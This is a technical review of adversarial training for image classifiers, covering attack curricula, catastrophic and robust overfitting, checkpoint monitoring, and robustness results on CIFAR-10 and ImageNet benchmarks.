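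Sitawarin and colleagues adjusted the difficulty for each image separately, in work that first appeared under the name "progressive hardening". Their simpler method defines difficulty as the probability the network gives to the most likely wrong label minus the probability it gives to the correct one. Difficulty runs from −1, when the network is certain of the right answer, to 1, when it is certain of a wrong one. PGD stops changing an image once its difficulty passes a limit, which rises from 0 to 1 during training.

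Suppose an attack has changed an image so that the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.35 and a wrong one 0.55. The difficulty is the difference, 0.2. Early in training, when the limit is 0, PGD stops there. Later, when the limit is 0.5, it continues. At a limit of 1, it never stops early, and the method becomes full adversarial training.

The results under AutoAttack were mixed for robustness but better for clean accuracy throughout:

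| Dataset, network and budget | Full adversarial training: clean / robust | Rising limit: clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small, 8/255 | 80.67% / 45.19% | 83.99% / 44.54% |
| CIFAR-10, large, 8/255 | 86.18% / 49.72% | 86.84% / 50.75% |
| CIFAR-100, small, 8/255 | 51.76% / 21.93% | 57.90% / 22.93% |
| CIFAR-10, small, 16/255 | 63.66% / 23.78% | 66.99% / 22.42% |
| Imagenette, 16/255 | 49.10% / 28.00% | 72.20% / 31.25% |

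The largest gain was on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, where full adversarial training had done badly even on clean images. Sitawarin and colleagues attribute the gains to a smoother loss, one that varies less abruptly as the weights change, and they measured a smoother loss late in training. They expected this to narrow the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images, but on CIFAR-10 the gap was 2.33 points with the rising limit and 2.42 without it, a difference well within the margin of error.

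Their comparison also shows that measured robustness depends heavily on the attack used to test it. Another method, which adjusts the size of the perturbation for each image, had looked robust to PGD on MNIST, but its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was zero.

Friendly adversarial training, the method in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020), removes the need to choose how fast the limit rises. It stops PGD near the decision boundary. As the network becomes more robust, PGD takes more steps to get there, so the attacks grow stronger automatically. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) found that stopping attacks early can raise clean accuracy while keeping robust accuracy under ten-step PGD about the same.

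### Attacking only part of each batch

A developer can attack some of the images in every batch instead of skipping attacks for whole epochs. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (Ye, Wang and Bhandare, 2025) attacked a quarter of them, favouring images near the decision boundary. Closeness was measured by the margin, which is the network's score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other label. The chance of choosing an image is inversely proportional to the size of its margin. For example, three images with margins of 0.5, 1 and 4 have weights of 2, 1 and 0.25, so a single draw picks the first 62% of the time and the last 8%. The formula ignores the sign of the margin, so an image that the network gets badly wrong is as unlikely to be chosen as one it gets easily right.

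For the first two epochs, the program chooses images at random, because early margins are unreliable. After that, each update combines the loss on the attacked images with the clean loss on the whole batch. Ye and colleagues tested the models with 40-step PGD on CIFAR-10:

| Images attacked | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 78.73% | 38.02% |
| A quarter, chosen by margin | 79.32% | 40.25% |
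| A quarter, chosen by gradient | 73.48% | 32.19% |
| A quarter, chosen at random | 71.28% | 30.23% |
| None | 89.27% | 11.55% |

The gradient method favours images whose gradient points in nearly the same direction as the batch average. It did only slightly better than random choice, so the result depends heavily on how the developer selects the images. The choice mattered less on MNIST, where margin selection gave 91.25%, random selection 88.98% and full adversarial training 91.14%.

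Two of the CIFAR-10 results call for caution. The network that never trained on attacks kept 11.55% robust accuracy, but Gupta and colleagues' ordinarily trained networks had almost none under a ten-step attack with the same budget. The test attack may have been weaker than its 40 steps suggest. Attacking randomly selected images also gave much lower clean accuracy than full adversarial training, even though the network trained this way had a clean loss on every image. Ye and colleagues list AutoAttack among their tests but don't give results for it or report how much their figures vary between runs.

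Training time also fell by less than expected from the drop in passes. With Ye and colleagues' ten-step attack, images need an average of 3.75 passes instead of 11, which should cut the time by about two thirds. Training took 198.53 minutes instead of 255.62, a cut of 22%, although they describe it as nearly a twofold reduction.

### Adding attacks to a finished model, and stopping them

Adversarial fine-tuning takes a finished model and trains it on attacks for a few more epochs. Gupta and colleagues tried switching to attacks late in training and concluded that a developer cannot simply wait until the network has fully converged, because the learning rate is by then too low for it to adapt. Raising the learning rate again might help, but they did not test that.

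Delaying the attacks can work when training starts from a pretrained model. Wang and colleagues took a vision transformer, a type of image network, with general-purpose pretrained weights. They trained one version on CIFAR-10 with attacks from the start and another with 20 ordinary epochs before the attacks. The delayed version ended up ahead, but its robust accuracy took about ten epochs to catch up after the switch, longer than in the other networks. Both versions were generally less accurate than those networks.

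Fine-tuning can also use a curriculum, such as the one *DAC-LoRA* (2025) proposes for adapting a model with only a few training examples. For each example, the method starts with the weakest attack and scores how close it has come to the worst perturbation it can find, with lower scores meaning a stronger attack. If the score is above the current threshold, the method strengthens the attack and tries again. Yisen Wang and colleagues used the same score in a curriculum they proposed in 2019. In Sitawarin and colleagues' tests, that older curriculum produced less robustness than full adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 42.97% against 45.19% on the small network.

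None of these experiments returned to ordinary training after an adversarial phase, so they do not show directly how fast robustness fades once the attacks stop. The closest evidence is how quickly a network can lose robustness to one attack while it trains on another. Cai and colleagues followed a network through their curriculum on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. After the lesson with seven-step attacks, the network classified almost all images correctly under a six-step attack. By the lesson with nine-step attacks, its accuracy under the six-step attack had fallen below 10%, even though it was still training on adversarial examples. Some of the lost accuracy may have come from a narrow fit to six-step PGD, because the finished network had a robust accuracy of zero on the full set of attacks.

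Attacking in only one epoch out of four would leave the network without adversarial examples for three epochs at a time, which could lead to the same kind of forgetting. Attacking a quarter of every batch takes about as much computation and avoids those gaps. Cai and colleagues found that keeping earlier attacks in every batch raised the share of SVHN images that the network classified correctly under all the attacks used in training from 10.72% to 79.02%. But without quantisation, the same network had a robust accuracy of only 0.43% when the test included stronger attacks.

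## What do robustness tests at intermediate checkpoints of image classifiers reveal?

Researchers who attacked checkpoints during training found two ways a network can lose robustness even if every batch consists of adversarial examples. In catastrophic overfitting, a network trained on a one-step attack such as FGSM loses nearly all its robustness to PGD within an epoch or two, although it still resists the one-step attack. In robust overfitting, robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through training and then falls, although robust accuracy on training images keeps rising. In both cases, a developer who tests only the finished network gets a poor result and doesn't learn that an earlier checkpoint was more robust.

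### A sudden collapse

Wong and colleagues coined the term "catastrophic overfitting" while working out why earlier attempts at FGSM training had failed. Several choices could cause it, including starting the attack from the unaltered image, taking too large a step, or using an unsuitable learning rate schedule. In each case a reasonably robust network fell to 0% accuracy under PGD, even on its training images.

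They caught the collapse by running five-step PGD on a single batch of 128 training images at the end of each epoch and stopping the run if robust accuracy suddenly dropped. One batch is enough because the drop is so large. A network with 40% robust accuracy classifies about 51 of the 128 attacked images correctly, while a collapsed network gets almost none right.

| One-step training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
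|---|---|---|
| No random start, full run | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| No random start, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| Random start, step of 16/255, full run | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Random start, step of 16/255, stopped early | 70.93% | 40.38% |
| Random start, step of 10/255, full run | 83.81% | 46.06% |

Stopping early preserved a robust accuracy of about 40% but lowered clean accuracy by about 15 points. Both stopped runs ended before the learning rate had finished falling, which may explain much of that drop. The run in the last row, which did not collapse, did better than either stopped run. Its clean accuracy is lower than that of the two collapsed networks, so a developer who chose by clean accuracy would have picked a network with no robustness.

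### Why the one-step attack stops working

Wong and colleagues suspected that FGSM's perturbations were too uniform. Without a random start, FGSM changes nearly every colour value by the full budget, so the network might learn to resist only those extreme changes. In their tests, PGD's perturbations did tend to lie further inside the budget on a collapsed network than on one that had not collapsed.

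Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this idea in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*. They trained a network with ten-step PGD, but after each attack they pushed every colour value to the edge of the budget, which made the perturbations as extreme as FGSM's. The network still reached 50.64% robust accuracy, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD training. Extreme perturbations therefore do no harm as long as the attack finds ones that raise the loss.

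Their own explanation starts from the assumption behind FGSM. One step finds the worst perturbation if the gradient is the same everywhere within the budget. To measure how nearly this holds, they compared the gradient at an image with the gradient at a randomly shifted copy:

gradient alignment = average over (x, y) and η of cos( ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y) )

Here η is random noise within the budget. The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In a run of FGSM training on CIFAR-10, the collapse came at around epoch 23:

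| | Before the collapse | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

A made-up loss curve shows how accuracy under the two attacks can move in opposite directions. Suppose the loss changes like this as an attacker moves an image along the FGSM direction:

| Change per colour value | 0 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 |
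|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.2 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.1 |

FGSM takes a single step to 8/255, where the loss is even lower than on the original image. PGD takes smaller steps and finds the loss peak near 4/255. The network already classifies the image at 8/255 well, so training on that image does almost nothing to remove the peak.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also produced the collapse in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters. One filter became an edge detector that strongly amplified small amounts of noise. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about its value before the collapse. They could not find individual filters that caused the collapse in deep networks, so the mechanism there is less certain.

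Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, asks why training does not reverse the collapse in robustness. He saved the weights every 100 batches during FGSM training, together with a running average of them. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. He then measured the loss on the training attack at steps between the averaged weights and the collapsed ones. That loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, although 69–77% of the robustness disappeared. The training loss therefore did almost nothing to push the weights back. This explains why the network stays collapsed better than it explains why the weights moved that way.

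The collapse also looked less sudden in more frequent tests. Images classified by a small margin tended to lose their robustness first, and 16% of the initially robust images lost it at least 100 batches before the median image did. The directions of the training attack and of PGD began to diverge 200–300 batches before robust accuracy fell, but tests at the end of each epoch gave no reliable warning.

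Other proposed explanations of the collapse concern what the network learns from the attacked images. Lin's thesis, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, links the onset to "abnormal" adversarial examples, which the attack generates to mislead the network but which don't mislead it. Training on them distorts the decision boundary and produces more of them, and suppressing them can prevent the collapse. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network has learned to respond to a hidden pattern. On this account, the network responds to the pattern that the attack adds and relies less on the image itself. Both accounts fit the jump in FGSM accuracy, and neither conflicts with the loss of gradient alignment.

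### Preventing or undoing the collapse

*SORA* (2026) groups many of the remedies into randomising the attack, adding a penalty to the loss and adapting the attack's step size. A random start often only postpones the problem. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that it delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to epoch 70. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that with a random start, FGSM training worked at budgets up to 9/255 instead of 6/255, but robust accuracy was zero at 10/255.

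A penalty called GradAlign adds one minus the gradient alignment to the loss. FGSM training with this penalty did not collapse even after 200 epochs, or in separate tests with a perturbation budget of 32/255. But the penalty made training about three times slower than plain FGSM, which cancels much of the time saved by not using PGD.

Developers can also repair the collapse after it happens. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) switched to PGD training for a few batches whenever the network collapsed. The network recovered each time and later collapsed again, but it was still robust at the end of training, even without a random start.

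Pan's remedy is to replace the weights with their running average when accuracy under PGD on 1,000 validation images falls more than eight points below its best value so far. He chose eight because accuracy never dipped by more than 6.5 points in healthy runs, but dipped by at least 9.6 in the first bad epoch of every collapse. In one run, final robust accuracy with this rule was 50.61% under AutoAttack. With a ten-point threshold, the reset in the same run came one epoch later, when the average already included some of the damaged weights, and final robust accuracy was 7.94%.

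The evidence for this remedy is still thin. None of Pan's four CIFAR-10 runs with the rule ended in collapse, compared with two of four without it, but the rule triggered a reset in only one of the four runs that used it. He calculates that four runs without a collapse are consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The remedy also failed on plain FGSM training, the method he had used to study the collapse, because the average drifted along with the weights over a longer run.

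### A slower decline after the peak

Robust overfitting also affects networks trained with PGD, so using a stronger training attack does not prevent it. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed how widespread it is by training networks for much longer than necessary and testing them throughout:

| Dataset and budget | Best robust accuracy | Robust accuracy at the end | Fall in points |
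|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |

On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy peaked shortly after epoch 100, when the learning rate dropped to a tenth of its previous value. Clean accuracy rose slightly between the best checkpoint and the end of training, from 86.1% to 86.6%, so it didn't reveal the decline in robust accuracy. The ImageNet figure is the least certain because robust accuracy varied widely over the last five epochs.

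Rice and colleagues tried several standard remedies for overfitting on a smaller CIFAR-10 network. Early stopping gave 53.1% robust accuracy. Without early stopping, blanking out a square of each training image gave 51.2%, blending pairs of images gave 50.9%, and penalising large weights gave 47.0% at best. Smoother learning rate schedules and larger networks did not remove the decline, although larger networks were more robust overall. Adding unlabelled images worked about as well as early stopping on average, and the best checkpoint from that run reached 59.8%. But robust accuracy in the run varied by several points from epoch to epoch, so some of that checkpoint's lead may be luck.

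Researchers still disagree about what causes the decline. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) summarises experiments that point to a loss that changes sharply when the weights change, and to memorisation of training examples that the network cannot classify robustly. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) emphasises statistical error, the difference between a limited training set and the full range of images, and proposes a training objective that allows for it. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), the decline was much milder with an attack budget of 2/255 than with larger ones. Anyone who attributes the decline to ordinary memorisation would also have to explain why it depends so much on the size of the attack.

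Averaging the weights over training is one of the more effective remedies. Pan lists benchmark results in which averaging raised the robust accuracy of PGD training on CIFAR-10, measured with AutoAttack, from 44.33% to 50.49%. The benchmark already chose checkpoints by robust validation accuracy, so this gain was in addition to any from choosing a good checkpoint. Still, *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* describes both early stopping and averaging as partial solutions.

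Catastrophic and robust overfitting seem to be separate problems. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that networks trained with GradAlign still became slightly less robust in long runs, although they never collapsed. The two problems also show up in different measurements:

| Measurement | Catastrophic overfitting | Robust overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Often rises | Changes little on CIFAR-10 |
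| Training attack on training images | Stays high or rises | Keeps rising |
| PGD on training images | Falls to almost zero | Keeps rising |
| PGD on validation images | Usually falls to almost zero | Falls gradually |

Wong and colleagues' check on a training batch would therefore miss robust overfitting. Only images kept out of training can reveal it.

### Choosing a checkpoint without bias

A developer can apply early stopping by saving checkpoints during the run and afterwards keeping the one with the highest robust validation accuracy, so the run does not have to end at exactly the right moment. Choosing the checkpoint by its accuracy on the test set would bias the result, because the same images would be used both to select the network and to evaluate it.

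The bias arises because every score includes some random error, and the checkpoint with the highest score probably has a larger upward error than most. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true robust accuracy of 50%, and their scores on 10,000 test images have independent errors. Each score then has a standard error of 0.5 points, and the highest will be about 0.9 points too high on average. With 1,000 images, it would be about three points too high. Real checkpoints are tested on the same images, so their errors are correlated and the bias is smaller.

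Rice and colleagues tested how much choosing a checkpoint by its test-set accuracy inflates reported robustness. They set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images for validation and used them to choose a checkpoint. Its robust accuracy on the test set was 53.1%, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint that scored highest on the test set. The 0.2-point difference is small, but many published improvements are only a few tenths of a point.

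Comparing one method's best checkpoint with another's last one causes much larger errors. Rice and colleagues found that TRADES' apparently substantial advantage over PGD training on CIFAR-10 disappeared when both were stopped early. TRADES' published robust accuracy of 56.6% depended on early stopping, and plain PGD training reached 57.7% when it was also stopped early, with the same network and test attack. The team chose the PGD checkpoint with the test set, so 57.7% may be slightly too high.

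### A monitoring plan

The following plan would catch most cases of both problems in a CIFAR-10 run:

1. Set aside 1,000 training images for validation and leave the test set alone.
2. After each epoch, save the weights and attack the validation images with 20-step PGD.
3. Record clean accuracy, accuracy under the training attack and accuracy under PGD.
4. If accuracy under PGD drops more than eight points below its best value, check for a collapse and, if there is one, go back to an earlier checkpoint.
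5. At the end, choose the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy under PGD and test it once on the test set with AutoAttack.

The 95% margin of error for n images and a robust accuracy of p is

1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

With 1,000 images and an accuracy of 50%, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × 0.0158, or about 3.1 points. That is precise enough to detect a collapse or an eight-point fall, but not to rank checkpoints that differ by one point.

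The test's cost is easiest to count in forward-backward passes per image. Twenty steps on 1,000 images take 20,000 passes. An epoch of seven-step adversarial training on 50,000 images takes 50,000 × 8 = 400,000, so the test adds 5%. More images give a smaller margin but quickly become expensive:

| Validation images | 95% margin | Cost as a share of one training epoch |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 8.7 points | 0.6% |
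| 1,000 | 3.1 points | 5% |
| 5,000 | 1.4 points | 25% |
| 10,000 | 1.0 point | 50% |

Comparisons between checkpoints can be more precise than these margins suggest, because each checkpoint is tested on the same images. Suppose that, of the 1,000 images, the network classifies 60 correctly under attack only at the earlier checkpoint and 30 only at the later one. Robust accuracy has fallen by three points, and the margin on that difference is only about 1.9 points, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

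One-step training needs a different schedule because an epoch takes only 100,000 passes, so the 20-step test would add 20% to the computation, and because a network can collapse well before the epoch ends. In one of Pan's runs, most of the collapse happened within 75 batches. Wong and colleagues' five-step check on 128 images takes 640 passes, so running it every 50 batches of 128 images would add 5%. The developer could then run the larger test every few epochs.

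The validation attack needs enough steps to detect a collapse. In Pan's runs, a network still had 86% robust accuracy against three PGD steps of size 2/255 when ten-step PGD had already shown it to be collapsing. The developer also has to recompute the attack for each checkpoint, because input gradients can change greatly during training. In *Self-Ensemble Protection*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022) compared these gradients on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and found them nearly perpendicular between checkpoints 24 epochs apart. Those checkpoints came from ordinary training, so the gradients of adversarially trained checkpoints may be more alike.

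Two technical details can distort the results. Averaged weights need fresh batch normalisation statistics before testing, and Pan found that without them an averaged network did no better than guessing. He also found that adding tests within an epoch changed which runs collapsed, because the tests drew random numbers that training would otherwise have used. Giving the tests their own random number generator avoids this.

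The eight-point threshold comes from Pan's networks and training settings, so it may need adjusting for others. Even a well-chosen threshold can miss a collapse. One of his runs kept a high validation accuracy under ten-step PGD but lost its robustness on the test set, and he knew of no validation measurement that would have revealed this. Without the final test, a developer could have released that network as robust.

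## How does the robustness gained compare across methods for image classifiers?

On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gives a network no measurable robustness. The PGD training that Mądry and colleagues introduced in 2017 gives 44% robust accuracy, and the top network on the standard ranking reaches 74%. About half of that 30-point improvement came from better training methods applied to the same network and training images. The rest came with more training images, larger networks and more computation.

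### How RobustBench measures robustness

RobustBench runs AutoAttack on every CIFAR-10 network with the same budget, 8/255, so its figures can be compared directly. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, describe the four parts of AutoAttack:

1. A version of PGD that adjusts its own step size tries to raise the usual training loss.
2. The same attack runs again with a loss based on the gaps between the network's scores for different classes.
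3. An attack called FAB looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label.
4. Square Attack sees only the network's outputs and searches without gradients.

The second loss is there because a network can weaken gradients just by making its scores larger. If the correct class scores 5 and the next two classes score 3 and 1, the loss divides the lead over the runner-up (2) by the lead over the third class (4) to get 0.5. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves the ratio at 0.5, so the attack still has a useful gradient.

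AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to get misclassified, and an image counts as correct only if all four fail. The top-ranked network, by Bartoldson and colleagues, classifies 9,368 of the 10,000 unaltered test images correctly. AutoAttack gets it to misclassify 1,997 of those, which leaves 7,371 correct, or 73.71% of the test set.

Shortcuts in this test raise the score. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* used a quarter of the test images and 40 attack steps instead of 100, and its scores were about half a point higher than RobustBench's.

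RobustBench excludes networks that block gradients, behave randomly or run an optimisation while classifying. This rules out networks that round their inputs, because rounding blocks gradients. Cai and colleagues reported 65.93% robust accuracy for one such network in 2018, a figure that would still rank 13th today.

The ranking also uses a lower accuracy figure when someone finds a stronger attack. With MeanSparse added after training, the Bartoldson network had 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. An attack adapted to MeanSparse cut this to 73.10%, slightly below the 73.71% of the network without it.

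### The same network with different training

These results come from RobustBench's list as of April 2026. WideResNet-34-10, which appears most often, has 34 layers and is ten times as wide as the basic design.

| Training method | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Free training (Shafahi and colleagues) | WideResNet-34-10 | 86.11% | 41.47% |
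| Fast training (Wong and colleagues) | PreActResNet-18 | 83.34% | 43.21% |
| PGD (Mądry and colleagues) | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Progressive hardening (Sitawarin and colleagues) | WideResNet-34-10 | 86.84% | 50.72% |
| TRADES (Zhang and colleagues) | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| PGD, stopped early (Rice and colleagues) | WideResNet-34-20 | 85.34% | 53.42% |
| Friendly adversarial training | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.52% | 53.51% |
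| Reworked KL term (Cui and colleagues) | WideResNet-34-10 | 85.31% | 57.09% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Only the last network in the list was trained on extra images. The TRADES result uses a slightly smaller perturbation budget, about 7.9/255. With 10,000 test images, the margin of error is about one percentage point, so we can't tell from the list whether friendly adversarial training is better than TRADES.

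On WideResNet-34-10, free training takes less computation than the original PGD method and loses only 2.6 points of robust accuracy. TRADES gains nine points over PGD, but much of that may come from when training stopped. Rice and colleagues found that its advantage disappeared when they stopped both methods early. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) reports the highest robust accuracy for this network without extra images, 58.04%.

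Testing a network doesn't change its weights, so it can improve robustness only by helping the developer choose a better checkpoint. In Rice and colleagues' long CIFAR-10 run, choosing the best checkpoint instead of the last one raised accuracy under PGD by 8.2 points. Adversarial training had produced that robustness earlier in the run, and testing only identified the checkpoint that had it. Choosing among checkpoints from a run without adversarial training would gain almost nothing, since none of them is likely to be robust.

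*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that the fifth-ranked network's developers set aside 1,024 training images, attacked them with 40-step PGD every epoch and kept the best checkpoint.

### More images, larger networks and more computation

Extra training images have brought some of the largest gains. RobustBench lists several results for one large network, WideResNet-70-16:

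| Extra training images | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2020 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Real images | 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 1 million synthetic | 2021 | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 100 million synthetic | 2021 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 50 million synthetic, from a better generator | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The two results from 2020 come from the same project, so they give the clearest comparison. Extra images raised robust accuracy by 8.7 points and clean accuracy by 5.8. The later projects also changed other parts of training, so not all of their gains come from the images.

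Wu and colleagues isolated the effect of synthetic images more directly. They trained a vision transformer on different mixtures of real CIFAR-10 images and synthetic images drawn from a pool of 50 million. With real images only, it reached 56.85% robust accuracy under 40-step PGD and 77.16% clean accuracy. With nine synthetic images for every real one, robust accuracy rose to 73.77% and clean accuracy to 94.40%. Synthetic images alone gave almost the same results, 73.56% and 94.41%.

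One likely reason is that a network trained on so many different images has less chance to memorise any of them, which would reduce robust overfitting. This fits another result from Wu and colleagues, who kept the last checkpoint of each run instead of searching for the best one and still obtained some of the highest robust accuracies reported on CIFAR-10.

Larger networks also improve robustness, but by less. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) trained three networks with the same 100 million synthetic images. The smallest, PreActResNet-18, reached 58.50% on RobustBench, while WideResNet-28-10 reached 63.38% and WideResNet-70-16 reached 66.10%.

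*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, the paper by Bartoldson and colleagues, asks how a developer should divide computation between a larger network and more images. The team trained eight networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million synthetic images, then fitted a formula to the resulting loss:

loss = A / Nᵅ + B / Dᵝ + E

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, the second shrinks as the training set grows, and E is the loss that remains no matter how large both become. Better synthetic images lower both B and E. The formula also predicted the loss for two sets of synthetic images not used to fit it.

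According to the fit, the network and the training set should grow at about the same rate. With 100 times as much computation, the best choice is a network about nine times as large, trained on about 11 times as many images. By this measure the previous record holder, with 267 million weights, was too large for its training set. A network with 79 million weights, trained with the same computation, reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the larger network.

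The record network used 300 million different synthetic images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Its robust accuracy was three percentage points above the previous record.

### A predicted ceiling

The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end GPUs. That is close to a billion times the compute of their largest run, so the estimate depends on the formula holding far outside the range they tested. The estimate also assumes WideResNets and current training methods.

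To find out why there might be a ceiling, three of the researchers and the language model GPT-4 tried to classify the 2,629 attacked images that the team's best network got wrong. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, about 7% of the whole test set. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. For example, the attack had made a horse look like another animal. In the rest, no object was clearly visible.

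The benchmark by Croce and colleagues uses budgets that researchers chose so that an image's true label should stay the same after any allowed change. At 8/255 on images of 32 by 32 pixels, the true label apparently does change sometimes, so a network can be marked wrong for a reasonable answer.

The three people correctly classified about 64% of the 2,629 images on average. If they had also classified the other 7,371 correctly, their overall accuracy would have been 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. This is some evidence for the prediction, but the study was small and the raters belonged to the team that made the prediction. The attacks also targeted the network, so the figure doesn't measure how well people would resist attacks made to fool them.

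Removing the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. The second figure is probably slightly too high, because the team looked for invalid images only among the network's mistakes. Even by that figure, the network fails on about a fifth of the images that people can still recognise.

### Newer results and ImageNet

The top of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list has not changed since 2024, but the list omits some strong results. Wu and colleagues reported 95.76% clean and 74.97% robust accuracy for a large vision transformer, which puts its robust accuracy 1.3 points above the listed leader's. They ran AutoAttack themselves and compared training settings by test-set accuracy, which can inflate the result slightly. A smaller version trained for 2,000 epochs reached 71.31% robust accuracy, so much of the gain came from using a larger network and training it five times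 as long.

One-step training, which takes less compute, has improved much less. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 42.43% robust accuracy under AutoAttack for its new method, below the original PGD result. The method is more stable at larger perturbations, however. At 12/255 it kept 32.13% robust accuracy, while FGSM fell to zero both with and without a random start. The network that scored 42.43% under AutoAttack scored 51.31% under 50-step PGD, so comparing a PGD score from one paper with an AutoAttack score from another could make equally robust networks seem about nine points apart.

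ImageNet has larger photographs and 1,000 classes, and RobustBench uses a budget of 4/255 for it. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) gives AutoAttack results on 1,000 ImageNet images for four networks, all trained with three-step PGD. Robust accuracy ranged from 42.2% for a ResNet-101 with 45 million weights to 62.3% for Swin-L, a transformer with 197 million. Size doesn't explain the whole difference, because the ResNet also had a shorter training schedule and weaker data augmentation. Singh, Croce and Hein found in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) that even small changes to the architecture, such as replacing the layers that first process the image, can affect robustness a good deal.

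The most robust ImageNet network in *VanillaBench*, whose robust networks come from RobustBench, is a Swin-L with MeanSparse, which has 62.12% robust accuracy. That figure may be too high, since an adapted attack lowered MeanSparse's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about two points. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports 71.0% robust and 83.9% clean accuracy for a very large vision transformer. The model was trained on 5.12 billion samples at a resolution of 84 pixels, then on far fewer at higher resolutions. As on CIFAR-10, the largest reported gain came with a large increase in scale.

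A network with high robust accuracy can still classify images differently from people. Reznik and colleagues created 1,008 images, each of which two robust networks labelled differently, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four networks used to make the images agreed with people about half the time. This average is not very informative, because one of the two disagreeing networks always matches the person's choice. A better test used 17 robust networks that were not involved in making the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

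### The loss of clean accuracy

In 2018 Tsipras and colleagues argued that any training method that makes a classifier robust must also lower its clean accuracy. Their argument concerns data in which many weak clues together are more reliable than one strong clue, but an attacker can reverse the weak ones.

Suppose a classifier has to tell two classes apart using one strong clue and 100 independent weak ones. The strong clue indicates the right class 95% of the time, and an attacker cannot change it. Each weak clue has a mean of 0.3 for one class and −0.3 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The average of the weak clues has a standard deviation of 0.1, so it indicates the right class 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change each weak clue by up to 0.6 can shift its mean from 0.3 to −0.3, and the average then indicates the wrong class 99.9% of the time.

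After this attack, the weak clues look exactly like those of an unaltered input from the other class. Whenever the classifier gets the attacked input right, it must therefore get the matching input from the other class wrong. The strong clue can make the attacked version at most 95/5, or 19, times as common as the matching one, so

robust accuracy ≤ 19 × clean error rate

A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy. Reaching 95% robust accuracy requires clean accuracy to drop to 95% or lower. A classifier that relies only on the strong clue reaches 95% on both.

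The proof shows that such a conflict can exist, but not how strong it is in photographs. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) argues that the conflict comes partly from how researchers define robustness, since the usual definition penalises any change in the prediction within the budget. Its method does not clearly avoid the conflict on RobustBench. With WideResNet-70-16 and a million synthetic images, it reached 89.01% clean and 63.35% robust accuracy, compared with 88.54% and 64.20% for an earlier method with the same network and number of synthetic images.

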